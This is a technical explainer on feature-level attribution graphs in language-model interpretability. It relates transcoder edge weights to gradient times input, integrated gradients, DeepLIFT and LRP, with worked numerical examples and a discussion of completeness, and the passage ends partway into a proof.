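# Attribution axioms and feature-level attribution graphs: completeness, sensitivity, implementation invariance and the choice of baseline

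## What an attribution graph is and how its edges are computed

An attribution graph is a diagram of how a language model produced one output on one prompt. Most of its nodes are features, internal units that are active on few inputs and often correspond to a concept a person can name, such as Polish surnames or text inside square brackets. Each edge has a number that measures how much one node contributes to another. The graphs took their present form in *Circuit Tracing* (2025), by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic.

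The number on each edge is an attribution, the share of an output assigned to one of the variables that produced it. For example, the function f(x, y) = 3x + 2y equals 16 at x = 2, y = 5, and a natural division gives 6 to x and 10 to y. Each share here is the variable's gradient multiplied by its change from a baseline. The gradient is the rate at which the output changes when one variable changes and the other stays fixed, which is 3 for x and 2 for y. The baseline is the reference state from which the change is measured, in this case x = 0 and y = 0. With a baseline of x = 1, the share of x would fall to 3, although the function and the input are the same.

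For a linear function, the choice of baseline determines the attributions. Neural networks are nonlinear, so their gradients change with the input, and reasonable methods give different attributions even with the same baseline. Researchers proposed axioms to judge between these methods. Completeness requires the attributions to add up to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. Sensitivity requires a nonzero attribution for a variable if changing it alone changes the output, and a zero attribution if the function does not depend on it. Implementation invariance requires the same attributions for any two networks that compute the same function.

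The axioms come from research on inputs such as pixels and words. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys current work on the insides of models and connects it with the earlier literature on saliency maps and feature attribution. The connection is direct in attribution graphs, because an edge weight is an activation times a gradient. Explaining which gradient requires some background on how a transformer works.

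### The parts of a transformer

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a vector called its embedding. That vector starts the residual stream, a running sum at each token position. Every layer computes two updates and adds them to the stream. Slightly simplified from Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, the two steps are:

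x_mid = x + attention(x and the streams at earlier positions)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so the stream at any depth equals the embedding plus the outputs of all earlier attention and MLP layers. Everything below depends on this, because a sum is easy to divide among its terms.

Attention moves information between positions. Each attention head computes a pattern, which is a set of weights over the current token and the earlier ones. The head multiplies the vectors at those positions by a fixed matrix, the OV matrix (for "output" and "value"), and adds up the results using these weights. The pattern depends nonlinearly on the residual stream, but with the pattern held fixed, the head's output is a linear function of the stream.

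The multilayer perceptron (MLP) works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each of the resulting numbers (the neurons), and multiplies by a second matrix. Before each attention or MLP layer, a normalisation step divides the vector by a measure of its size. After the last layer, the model compares the stream with each vocabulary token's unembedding vector to get the logits, the scores that determine its next-token probabilities.

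The model's nonlinearity comes from the attention patterns, the normalisation denominators and the MLP neurons. Circuit tracing holds the patterns and denominators constant and replaces the neurons.

### Features and transcoders

Neurons don't work well as graph nodes because many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts. This is probably because a model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons. Researchers usually address this with sparse dictionary learning, in which they train a second, much wider network to re-express a vector of activations using only a few of its many units. The best-known kind, the sparse autoencoder, reconstructs the same vector it receives.

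Dunefsky and colleagues describe a drawback of using autoencoders to trace a computation. Let z be the activation of a feature before an MLP and z' the activation of a feature after it. A standard attribution is z times the derivative of z' with respect to z. That derivative depends on all the neurons of the MLP, so it changes with every input, and a connection found on one prompt does not reliably predict the connection on another.

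A transcoder avoids the problem. It is a wide, sparse network trained to imitate an MLP layer's output from that layer's input. With the biases included, as Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026), in *CLT-Forge*, write it, the encoder and decoder are:

a = JumpReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

ŷ = W_dec a + b_dec

Here x is the MLP's input, a is the vector of feature activations and ŷ is the approximation to the MLP's output. Row i of W_enc is the encoder vector of feature i, and column i of W_dec is its decoder vector. The dot product of x with the encoder vector, plus a bias, gives the feature's preactivation. JumpReLU leaves the preactivation unchanged if it is above a threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. With a threshold of 1, a preactivation of 0.9 gives an activation of 0, and 1.1 gives 1.1. Each active feature adds its decoder vector, scaled by its activation, to ŷ. Training minimises the squared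 difference between ŷ and the true MLP output, plus a penalty that keeps most activations at zero.

A transcoder, like the MLP it imitates, consists of two matrices with a nonlinear function in between. In *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) argue that the transcoder differs in its sparsity. Its hidden units are the interpretable units, so an analysis can stop at them instead of passing through them.

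Dunefsky and colleagues inspected 50 random transcoder features and 50 random autoencoder features from one layer of a model with 410 million parameters, without knowing which were which. They judged 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the autoencoder features interpretable, but the sample is small and the researchers were the judges. More recently, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) describes many transcoder features in its subtitle as "neurons in disguise". If so, the dictionary would be less valuable, but the edge formula would not change, since the same procedure also runs with plain MLP neurons as nodes, as Ameisen and colleagues point out.

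Their own graphs use a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the stream at one layer but has a separate decoder vector for the MLP output of that layer and of every later one. The reconstruction at layer ℓ therefore draws on the features of all layers up to ℓ:

ŷ(ℓ) = sum over k ≤ ℓ of W_dec(k to ℓ) a(k)

Cross-layer transcoders produce shorter graphs. When a concept stays active through many layers, per-layer transcoders tend to produce a node for it at each layer, while a cross-layer transcoder can often represent it with one. However, for a model with L layers, a cross-layer transcoder has about L/2 times as many decoder parameters as per-layer transcoders, or roughly nine times as many for an 18-layer model. Ameisen and colleagues trained dictionaries of up to 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Academic groups can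 train smaller versions. Draye and colleagues trained one with 65,536 features in each of the 16 layers of the open model Llama-3.2-1B, which took 17 hours on a single machine with eight GPUs.

### The local replacement model

Replacing all of a model's MLPs with transcoders gives a replacement model, which only roughly copies the original. With the largest cross-layer transcoder for the 18-layer model, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on about 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues tested only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence, so easy cases did not raise the figure. Small errors at one layer also feed into the next, so *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* measures reconstruction (how close each transcoder's output is to its MLP's) separately from replacement (how close the whole substituted model's predictions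 are to the original's).

A copy that departs from the original on half the prompts is no basis for explaining a particular output. The method therefore builds a closer copy, the local replacement model, for one prompt at a time:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns, its normalisation denominators, and the input and output of every MLP.
2. Put transcoder features in place of the MLPs, and compute their activations from the recorded MLP inputs.
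3. Freeze the attention patterns and the denominators, which means holding them at their recorded values so that no gradient flows through them.
4. At each layer and position, add an error node. It holds the true MLP output minus the transcoder's reconstruction, as a constant vector.

On the prompt it was built for, the local replacement model reproduces every activation and logit of the original model. Its only remaining nonlinearity is the threshold inside each feature.

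The error nodes guarantee this exact agreement for any transcoder, even one that always returns zero, because they contain whatever part of the MLP output the transcoder misses. Agreement on the prompt is therefore no evidence that the copy works in the same way as the original. Ameisen and colleagues compare this to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and drifts away from it elsewhere. They test for a shared mechanism, which they call mechanistic faithfulness, by changing activations and checking whether the original model responds as expected from the graph. In their experiments, the responses were generally consistent with the graphs qualitatively, with some deviations.

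### Nodes and edge weights

The graph of a prompt has four types of node:

- token embeddings, one for each token of the prompt, which have outgoing edges only;
- features, one for each feature that is active at a given position;
- error nodes, which also have outgoing edges only, since nothing in the local replacement model accounts for their content;
- output logits for the likeliest next tokens, which have incoming edges only.

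Now take a source feature s with activation a_s and decoder vector d_s, and a later target feature t with encoder vector e_t. The source adds the vector a_s d_s to the residual stream. Between s and t that vector can stay in the stream, pass through frozen attention heads, and undergo division by frozen denominators. All of these operations are linear, so a single matrix J describes their combined effect. J is the frozen Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the stream at t with respect to the stream at s, computed with every nonlinear part and every MLP output held constant. The vector that reaches t is a_s J d_s, and its dot product with e_t is the contribution of s to the preactivation of t. This gives the edge weight:

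A(s to t) = a_s w(s to t), where w(s to t) = e_t · J d_s

The second factor is the virtual weight w. The model doesn't store it as a parameter, but it acts as the weight of a direct connection from s to t. It is also the derivative of t's preactivation with respect to the activation of s in the local replacement model, along direct linear paths only. An edge is thus activation times gradient, with an implicit baseline of zero activation. If s belongs to a cross-layer transcoder, w is a sum with one term for each layer at which s writes before t reads.

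The other edges are computed the same way, but with different vectors. For edges from an embedding or error node, the node's own vector replaces a_s d_s. For edges into a logit, the token's unembedding vector replaces e_t. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which studies whether the Qwen-3 models plan words in advance, first subtracts the mean unembedding vector from the token's vector.

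J can be split further into a sum over routes. At each layer, a route either stays in the residual stream, which leaves the vector unchanged, or goes through an attention head, which multiplies the vector by the frozen attention weight and the OV matrix. For example, in a two-dimensional stream, suppose feature s in layer 1 has activation 4 and decoder vector (1, 0.5), and feature t in layer 2 at the same token has encoder vector (0.8, 0.4). Layer 2 has one attention head, which attends to this same token with weight 0.5 and whose OV matrix swaps the two coordinates. The denominator before layer 2's MLP is 2, and the one before the head is 1.

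| Route from s to t | Vector at t per unit of activation | Dot product with (0.8, 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream only | (1, 0.5) / 2 = (0.5, 0.25) | 0.5 |
| Through the attention head | 0.5 × (0.5, 1) / 2 = (0.125, 0.25) | 0.2 |
| Both routes | (0.625, 0.5) | 0.7 |

The virtual weight is 0.7 and the edge weight is 4 × 0.7 = 2.8. If the other edges into t add up to 0.2 and there are no biases, the preactivation of t is the sum of its incoming edges, 3.0. If the threshold of t is 1, t is active with a value of 3.0.

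In practice, software computes the edges without writing out J. In the procedure that *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* describes, the software places the target's encoder vector at the target's input as if it were a gradient, then runs one backward pass through the model with the nonlinear parts detached. This gives a gradient at every earlier point of the stream. Taking its dot product with each source's output vector gives all the edges into that target, and the software repeats the pass for each target. With a cap of 7,500 feature nodes, this took from a few seconds on the smallest Qwen-3 model (0.6 billion parameters) to a minute or two on the 14-billion-parameter model.

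The raw graphs are too large to read. With around a hundred active features at each position, even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. A pruning step keeps the nodes and edges that most influence the logits. With the default settings used by Ameisen and colleagues, pruning removes about 90% of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%.

### Direct effects and paths

Each edge records a direct effect, which is the influence of a source on a target that passes through no other feature. Indirect effects appear as paths made of several edges. One prompt in *Circuit Tracing* names a fictional body, the National Digital Analytics Group, and ends with an opening bracket and the letter N. The model completes the acronym with "DAG". In the graph, paths run from the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote each word's first letter in the correct position,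 then to features that promote "DAG" as a whole, and finally to the logit. The word features also have edges directly to the logit, which represent effects that attention heads carry without passing through any later feature.

The word "National" has hardly any influence in this graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word matters mainly by changing where the attention heads attend. The graph omits that kind of influence because it is computed with attention patterns frozen, so it shows what information moved from one token to another but not why the heads moved it.

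In the local replacement model, a direct effect on a preactivation is exact, but an effect along a path may not be, because each feature on the way has a threshold. Ge and colleagues make this point in general terms. In the example above, if t has a virtual weight of 0.5 on some logit, multiplying along the path from s through t gives a predicted contribution from s of 2.8 × 0.5 = 1.4. But setting s to zero lowers the preactivation of t from 3.0 to 0.2, which is below the threshold, so t switches off and the logit loses 3.0 × 0.5 = 1.5. The discrepancy is small here, but it grows when the threshold is high or when several sources together hold a feature just above it.

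### Where the method came from and where it has spread

Two groups independently derived the edge formula in the spring of 2024. Ge and colleagues, at Fudan University, showed that once the attention patterns are given, a model with transcoders in place of MLPs forms a graph in which every edge is a linear function. They used it to trace how GPT-2 Small keeps track of brackets. Their graphs include reconstruction errors as nodes without inputs, but they removed these nodes before the analysis.

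Dunefsky and colleagues emphasise a different advantage, which is that part of the calculation does not depend on the prompt. For two features at the same token, ignoring normalisation, the route through the residual stream contributes d_s · e_t to the virtual weight, and this term depends only on the transcoders. The source feature's activation then determines how much the connection matters on a given prompt. This separation also makes it possible to characterise a feature without looking at any text that activates it. For one GPT-2 feature, they ranked the whole vocabulary by direct effect on the feature and found fragments such as "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski" at the top, which suggests a feature for Polish and similar surnames.

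Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge both groups and describe their own method as essentially that of Dunefsky and colleagues. Their additions include cross-layer features, error nodes that stay in the graph, and a pruning procedure based on the whole graph. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) then released an open implementation, *circuit-tracer*, whose PyPI page now lists ready-made transcoders for open models of up to 27 billion parameters.

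*Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) extends the formula beyond text-only models to Gemma-3-4B, which also takes images. It writes the virtual weight as the same product of decoder vector, frozen Jacobian and encoder vector. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) applies the formula to FLUX.1, which generates images by removing noise in steps. FLUX.1 keeps separate residual streams for the prompt and the image, joined only by attention, so some edges run from a text feature to an image feature and others run the other way. The only change to the formula is an extra constant factor, because FLUX.1 scales each MLP output before adding it to the stream.

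Mazur and colleagues also checked how exact the local replacement model is in practice. On 512 prompts, they substituted it for the original model at a single denoising step and compared the final results. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction, was 0.985 for substitution at the first step and 1.000 for substitution at the last. They attributed the difference to rounding errors, which later steps amplify.

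## Gradient times input, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation

Between 2015 and 2017, before attribution graphs, researchers developed several methods for dividing a neural network's output among its inputs. One of them, gradient times input, has the same form as an edge weight in an attribution graph, which is an activation times a gradient. Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) have different formulas and usually give different attributions, but all four methods give the same number on a single edge.

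The networks below consist of layers in which each unit j computes a preactivation z_j from the units x_i before it, and then applies a nonlinear function f:

z_j = (sum over i of w_ij x_i) + b_j

h_j = f(z_j)

Here w_ij is a weight and b_j is a bias. F is the output of the whole network, and R_i is the attribution of input i. A superscript zero marks a value at the baseline, so x⁰_i is the baseline value of input i.

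### Gradient times input

R_i = x_i × ∂F/∂x_i

*Not Just a Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes this product as a first-order Taylor approximation. It estimates how much of the output would disappear if input i went to zero, assuming the gradient stays constant along the way. Earlier saliency maps for image classifiers showed only the size of the gradient at each pixel, and multiplying the gradient by the pixel values made the maps clearer.

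*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) gives a more basic reason for multiplying the gradient by the input. Suppose two investments will be worth C = 1.05 x_1 + 10 x_2 in ten years. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so the next dollar would add more to the final capital if put into the second investment. But if the investor put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first accounts for $105,000 of the final capital and the second for $10,000. Ancona and colleagues call the gradient a local attribution and the product a global one. In an attribution graph, the virtual weight is local in this sense and the edge weight is global.

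The formula's weakness is that it uses the gradient at only one point. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) illustrates this with a single unit that computes ReLU(x − 10), where ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. At x = 10.1 the output is only 0.1, but the gradient is 1, so gradient times input gives x an attribution of 10.1. At x = 9.9 the attribution is zero.

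### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, replaced the gradient at one point with an average over many points:

R_i = (x_i − x⁰_i) × ∫ ∂F/∂x_i dα, with the gradient taken at x⁰ + α(x − x⁰) and α running from 0 to 1

As α increases, the input moves in a straight line from the baseline x⁰ to its actual value x. For ReLU(x − 10) at x = 10.1 with a baseline of zero, the gradient is 0 until the input reaches 10, then 1 for the last 0.1. The attribution is therefore 0.1, which equals the output.

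With several inputs, the attributions add up to the line integral of the gradient from x⁰ to x. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, this integral equals F(x) − F(x⁰), so the method satisfies completeness if F is continuous. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image as the baseline for image models and a zero embedding for text models. Software approximates the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points and computes a gradient at each, whereas gradient times input needs only one gradient.

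### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT obtains a similar average from a single backward pass. It first runs the network twice, once on the input and once on a baseline, which Shrikumar and colleagues call the reference. Every unit then has an actual value and a reference value. Where backpropagation would use a derivative, DeepLIFT uses a multiplier, the finite change in one quantity divided by the finite change in another:

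- from unit i to the preactivation of unit j, the multiplier is the weight w_ij;
- across a nonlinear function, it is (f(z) − f(z⁰)) / (z − z⁰);
- from an input to the output, it is the product of the multipliers along each path, added up over all paths.

The attribution is R_i = (x_i − x⁰_i) × m_i, where m_i is the multiplier from input i to the output. In the example with a bias of −10, the preactivation rises from −10 to 0.1 while the output rises from 0 to 0.1, so the multiplier is 0.1/10.1 and the attribution is again 0.1.

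The DeepLIFT definition in this list uses the Rescale rule for nonlinear functions. Shrikumar and colleagues found that this rule can hide joint effects. If a network uses a ReLU to compute the smaller of two numbers, the rule assigns all the credit to that number and none to the other, although both determine the result. They therefore added a variant, RevealCancel, that handles positive and negative contributions separately. The comparisons below use the Rescale rule, as Ancona and colleagues do.

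### Layer-wise relevance propagation

LRP is the oldest of the three methods that modify or average the gradient. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced it to show which pixels led an image classifier to its decision. The output unit starts with a relevance equal to F(x), and each unit then distributes its relevance among the units that feed it. Under the epsilon rule, unit j passes to unit i the amount

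R(i from j) = R_j × w_ij x_i / (z_j + ε sign(z_j))

The relevance of unit i is the total it receives from the layer above. The small constant ε keeps the fraction from becoming huge when z_j is close to zero. Since z_j includes the bias b_j, when ε is negligible the units feeding j together receive R_j (1 − b_j/z_j), and the bias absorbs the rest.

Bach and colleagues define LRP by the constraint that total relevance should stay the same from layer to layer. The epsilon rule is one of several rules they propose. They considered LRP more general than derivative-based methods because it also works when f is not differentiable.

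Ancona and colleagues showed that epsilon-LRP and DeepLIFT can both run as ordinary backpropagation with one modification. Both methods replace the derivative of each nonlinear function with a different factor and leave the weights in the chain rule unchanged.

| Method | Attribution of input i | Factor for each nonlinear function | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | x_i × gradient | df/dz at the actual z | zero, implicit |
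| Epsilon-LRP, ε near 0 | x_i × modified gradient | f(z)/z | zero, implicit |
| DeepLIFT | (x_i − x⁰_i) × modified gradient | (f(z) − f(z⁰)) / (z − z⁰) | chosen by the user |
| Integrated gradients | (x_i − x⁰_i) × average gradient | df/dz at each point on the line | chosen by the user |

### A worked comparison

Consider a network with two inputs and two layers of ReLUs:

h_1 = ReLU(x_1 − 1)

h_2 = ReLU(x_2)

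F = ReLU(h_1 + h_2 − 1)

At x = (3, 2), both hidden units equal 2 and the output is 2 + 2 − 1 = 3. At the baseline (0, 0), the hidden units and the output are all zero, so the four methods have the same change of 3 to explain.

**Gradient times input.** All three ReLUs are active, so the gradient of F is 1 for each input. The attributions are 3 × 1 = 3 and 2 × 1 = 2. They add up to 5, which exceeds the output by 2 because the method attributes nothing to the two biases of −1.

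For integrated gradients, the input moves along the line (3α, 2α). Unit h_1 stays at zero until α = 1/3, after which the output's preactivation is (3α − 1) + 2α − 1 = 5α − 2. This becomes positive at α = 0.4, so the gradient with respect to each input is 0 for the first 40% of the line and 1 for the remaining 60%. The attributions are 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 and 2 × 0.6 = 1.2.

**DeepLIFT.** The output's preactivation rises from −1 to 3 and the output from 0 to 3, so the multiplier is 3/4. For h_1, the preactivation rises from −1 to 2 and the activation from 0 to 2, so the multiplier is 2/3. For h_2, both rise from 0 to 2, so the multiplier is 1. The attributions are 3 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 1.5 and 2 × 1 × 3/4 = 1.5.

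**Epsilon-LRP** starts from the output unit, whose relevance and preactivation are both 3. Each hidden unit contributes 2 to that preactivation and so receives a relevance of 3 × 2/3 = 2, while the bias receives −1. Input x_1 contributes 3 to h_1's preactivation of 2, so it receives 2 × 3/2 = 3. Unit h_2 passes all of its relevance, 2, to x_2.

| Method | x_1 | x_2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 3 | 2 | 5 |
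| Epsilon-LRP | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.8 | 1.2 | 3 |
| DeepLIFT | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |

Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT both account for the full change of 3, but they divide it differently. DeepLIFT averages the slope of each ReLU separately, as if its preactivation changed at a constant rate. The output's preactivation turns positive at α = 0.4, rather than at the α = 0.25 that a constant rate would give, because h_1 contributes nothing at the start. With only one layer of ReLUs and a linear output, every preactivation changes at a constant rate, and the two methods agree exactly.

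The discrepancy is often small in practice. Ancona and colleagues found a very high correlation between the two methods on several image and text classifiers. The correlation was lower on a recurrent network whose gates multiply one activation by another, and they advise against using this form of DeepLIFT on such networks.

### When the methods coincide

The four methods agree on every linear function if the baseline is zero. Let F(x) = (sum over i of w_i x_i) + b.

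- Gradient times input gives x_i w_i, because the gradient is w_i.
- Integrated gradients average a gradient that is w_i at every point, which gives (x_i − 0) w_i.
- DeepLIFT has the multiplier w_i, which also gives (x_i − 0) w_i.
- Epsilon-LRP starts with a relevance of F(x) and divides by a preactivation that is also F(x). These cancel as ε goes to zero, which leaves w_i x_i, provided that F(x) is not itself zero.

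The result also holds for a network made of several linear layers, because every factor in the earlier table is then 1. With a nonzero baseline, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT give w_i (x_i − x⁰_i), while gradient times input and layer-wise relevance propagation still give w_i x_i because their formulas don't include a baseline.

Some trained networks come close to this case. Ancona and colleagues tested a sentiment classifier with a single hidden layer, and all the methods gave practically the same attributions for film reviews. They also proved that a model must behave linearly to satisfy a stronger property: for every subset of inputs, the attributions add up to the effect of removing that subset.

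The agreement of LRP with gradient times input goes further and covers nonlinear ReLU networks, as in the worked comparison. The proof runs backward through the layers. Let G_j be the gradient of F with respect to the activation h_j, and suppose that R_j = h_j G_j. This is true of the output unit, whose relevance is F and whose gradient with respect to itself is 1. Unit j then passes to unit i the amount

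(w_ij x_i / z_j) × h_j G_j

If unit j is active, h_j equals z_j and the two cancel, leaving x_i w_ij G_j. If the unit is inactive, h_j is zero and the unit passes nothing, just as an inactive ReLU passes no gradient. Summing over j gives x_i times the gradient of F with respect to x_i. The relation therefore holds one layer down and, by induction, at the inputs.

Shrikumar and colleagues gave a version of this proof in 2016, and Ancona and colleagues derived the result from the factor f(z)/z, which equals the derivative of a ReLU on either side of zero. The conditions are that:

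- every nonlinear function is a ReLU;
- units do not multiply each other;
- ε is negligible;
- the denominator z_j includes the bias.

The biases can have any value, but Ancona and colleagues' proof that epsilon-LRP equals DeepLIFT with a zero baseline requires that the network have no biases and that every nonlinear function satisfy f(0) = 0.

Later papers differ in how they state the conditions. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) includes the bias in the denominator, while *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) omits it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) mentions the equivalence only for ReLU networks without biases, where the two versions of the rule are identical.

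When a network has biases, LRP's attributions depend on whether the denominators include them. In the worked comparison, including them reproduces gradient times input. Leaving them out gives each hidden unit 3 × 2/4 = 1.5, which passes in full to its input, so the attributions become 1.5 and 1.5, the same as DeepLIFT's. This match with DeepLIFT will occur in any such network whose hidden units and output are all zero at the zero baseline.

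The equivalence also fails for the smooth activation functions in many language models. GELU, for example, multiplies z by Φ(z), the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z. LRP therefore uses the factor Φ(z), while the derivative has an additional term. At z = −1, the LRP factor is about 0.16 and the derivative is about −0.08, so the two methods can give a contribution opposite signs. They agree again for the JumpReLU in a transcoder, because the LRP factor f(z)/z and the derivative are both 1 above the threshold and both 0 below it.

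### Why the methods agree on an edge

In the local replacement model, the preactivation of a target feature t is linear in the activations of its sources. Ameisen and colleagues designed the model this way because linearity makes attribution between features well defined. The proof for linear functions therefore applies, with the source activations as inputs and the virtual weights as weights. Each edge weight equals the attribution given by gradient times input, by integrated gradients and DeepLIFT with a zero baseline, and by epsilon-LRP.

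In the earlier example, the source activation is 4, the virtual weight is 0.7, and the target preactivation is 3.0. Gradient times input gives 4 × 0.7 = 2.8. Integrated gradients give the same result because the gradient stays at 0.7 as the source activation goes from 0 to 4. DeepLIFT also gives 2.8, since changing the source by 4 changes the preactivation by 2.8, which makes the multiplier 0.7. LRP assigns the source 2.8/3.0 of the target's relevance of 3.0, which is again 2.8.

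A researcher who accepts the local replacement model therefore doesn't need to choose between these methods when computing an edge. The methods can differ only in how they treat the frozen parts of the model and the thresholds between edges, and in their choice of baseline.

Attribution graphs hold the attention patterns and normalisation denominators constant, whereas gradient times input on the original model would also differentiate through them. Versions of LRP for transformers differ in how they treat the attention weights. CP-LRP also holds them constant. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) argue in *AttnLRP* that this leaves out part of the computation, and they derive rules that also pass relevance through the attention weights.

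The evidence on whether AttnLRP or CP-LRP is better is mixed. AttnLRP does better on tests that insert or delete inputs in order of their attributions. But You et al. compared both methods' attributions with the effect of removing one input at a time from BERT, a 2018 text model, and found that CP-LRP's matched it more closely. Holding the attention weights constant helped most in the middle and later layers, while AttnLRP's rules could do better in the early ones. These experiments concern attributions to whole inputs, so they only indirectly support freezing attention in a feature graph.

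In the same example, the target has a threshold of 1 and adds 3.0 × 0.5 = 1.5 to a logit. With a zero baseline for all sources, gradient times input, LRP and DeepLIFT each assign 1.4 of this to the main source and 0.1 to the others. Integrated gradients assign only about 0.93 and 0.07. Completeness fails because a JumpReLU is not continuous: its gradient is zero until the preactivation reaches 1, and the integral omits the jump in activation at that point.

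If the baseline turns off the main source and leaves the others at their values on the prompt, the target's preactivation at the baseline is 0.2 and its activation is 0. DeepLIFT's multiplier across the threshold becomes 3.0/2.8, and the source's attribution is 2.8 × (3.0/2.8) × 0.5 = 1.5, which is exactly what the logit loses when the source is removed. Gradient times input still gives 1.4.

### Which methods circuit researchers use now

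All four methods were introduced several years ago to explain a classifier's output in terms of its inputs. Circuits research applies parts of them to units inside the model. Attribution graphs, for example, use gradient times input on the local replacement model.

LRP has returned in relevance patching (RelP), which Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, developed to improve on attribution patching. Both methods approximate activation patching, an experiment in which a researcher replaces one component's activation with its value on a different prompt and measures the change in the output. Running this experiment separately for every component is expensive. Attribution patching instead estimates all the changes together by multiplying each difference in activation by a gradient. RelP replaces the gradient with the coefficient from LRP:

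score of component n = (n on the other prompt − n on the original prompt) · ρ_n

Here ρ_n is the coefficient that LRP passes back to component n. To compute it, RelP treats the attention weights and the normalisation denominators as constants, as an attribution graph does. It also treats the factor Φ(z) in a GELU as a constant, so f(z)/z replaces the derivative. Where two activations are multiplied, RelP halves the coefficient to avoid counting the product twice.

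Jafari and colleagues compared attribution patching with RelP on sentences such as "Then, Mary and John went to the shop. Mary gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "John". Using 100 pairs of prompts and eight models, they measured how well each method's scores correlated with the results of actual activation patching. RelP did better across the models, especially on MLP outputs and the residual stream. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation was 0.006 with attribution patching and 0.956 with RelP. Both methods need two forward passes and one backward pass, so RelP adds almost no computation. The test covers a single task with template sentences, but it shows that the ordinary gradient can be almost useless in a network where many nonlinear functions remain.

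Researchers also still use integrated gradients, mainly as a slower and more accurate standard for judging other methods. Jafari and colleagues found that RelP identified circuits for subject–verb agreement in the small model Pythia-70M about as faithfully as integrated gradients did, with less computation.

*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) reports similar agreement for individual MLP neurons in Pythia-1B. It adapts the RelP scores of *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) to a zero baseline, so each score is a neuron's activation times the modified gradient. RelP and integrated gradients shared 44 of their top 50 neurons, and all 18 neurons in the final circuit were in the top 35 of both rankings.

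The method in the same work gives too little weight to neurons whose effects depend on later MLP layers. The alternative can credit both an early neuron and a later one for the same effect, and the researchers found no clearly unbiased choice. An attribution graph avoids this problem for single edges, because each edge stops at the next feature. The problem returns when multiplying edges along a path to estimate a feature's total influence on the output.

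## Completeness: whether incoming edges add up to a feature's activity

An attribution method satisfies completeness if, for every input x and baseline x⁰, its attributions add up to the change in the function:

sum over i of R_i = F(x) − F(x⁰)

In the worked comparison above, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT satisfied completeness, while the attributions from gradient times input and epsilon-LRP summed to 2 more than the change in output. The edges of an attribution graph are also gradient times input, but they satisfy completeness exactly because the target feature's preactivation is a linear function of its inputs plus a constant.

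Sundararajan and colleagues describe completeness as a sanity check that an attribution accounts for the whole output. They consider it most useful when the size of the output matters, not just its ranking, as in a model that estimates insurance premiums.

### When each method satisfies the axiom

| Method | Sufficient conditions | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | F is continuous, and differentiable almost everywhere | any |
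| DeepLIFT | every nonlinear function acts on one number at a time | any |
| Gradient times input | F is linear plus a constant, or a ReLU network without biases | zero |
| Epsilon-LRP, ε near 0 | F is linear plus a constant, or a network without biases in which every nonlinear function has f(0) = 0 | zero |

Networks built from ReLUs, sigmoids and pooling meet the condition for integrated gradients. Sundararajan and colleagues add that attributions are also complete when the gradient is integrated along any other smooth path from the baseline to the input. Completeness therefore fixes the sum of the attributions but not how that sum is divided among the inputs.

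DeepLIFT satisfies the axiom one step at a time. At a linear step, the weighted changes in the inputs add up to the change in the preactivation, since the bias is the same in both runs and cancels. The multiplier then converts the change in the preactivation into the exact change in the activation. This doesn't require continuity, so it also covers the jump in a JumpReLU, which integrated gradients miss.

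Gradient times input satisfies completeness on ReLU networks without biases. Doubling the input to such a network doubles its output, and for any function that scales this way, the inputs times their gradients add up to the output.

LRP distributes F(x), not the change from a baseline. If the rule leaves the biases out of its denominators, the inputs together receive all of F(x), which equals the change from a zero baseline only if F(0) = 0. If the rule includes the biases, they take a share. According to *Revisiting LRP*, earlier versions of LRP for transformers also lost relevance at the input, violating conservation, because they ignored the positional encoding, which represents where each token is in the sequence. The paper's remedy treats each input as a pair of a token and a position, with rules that pass relevance to both.

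### Why the edges into a feature add up

A target feature t has encoder vector e_t, encoder bias b_t and preactivation h_t. The proof works by tracing everything that earlier parts of the model wrote to the residual stream.

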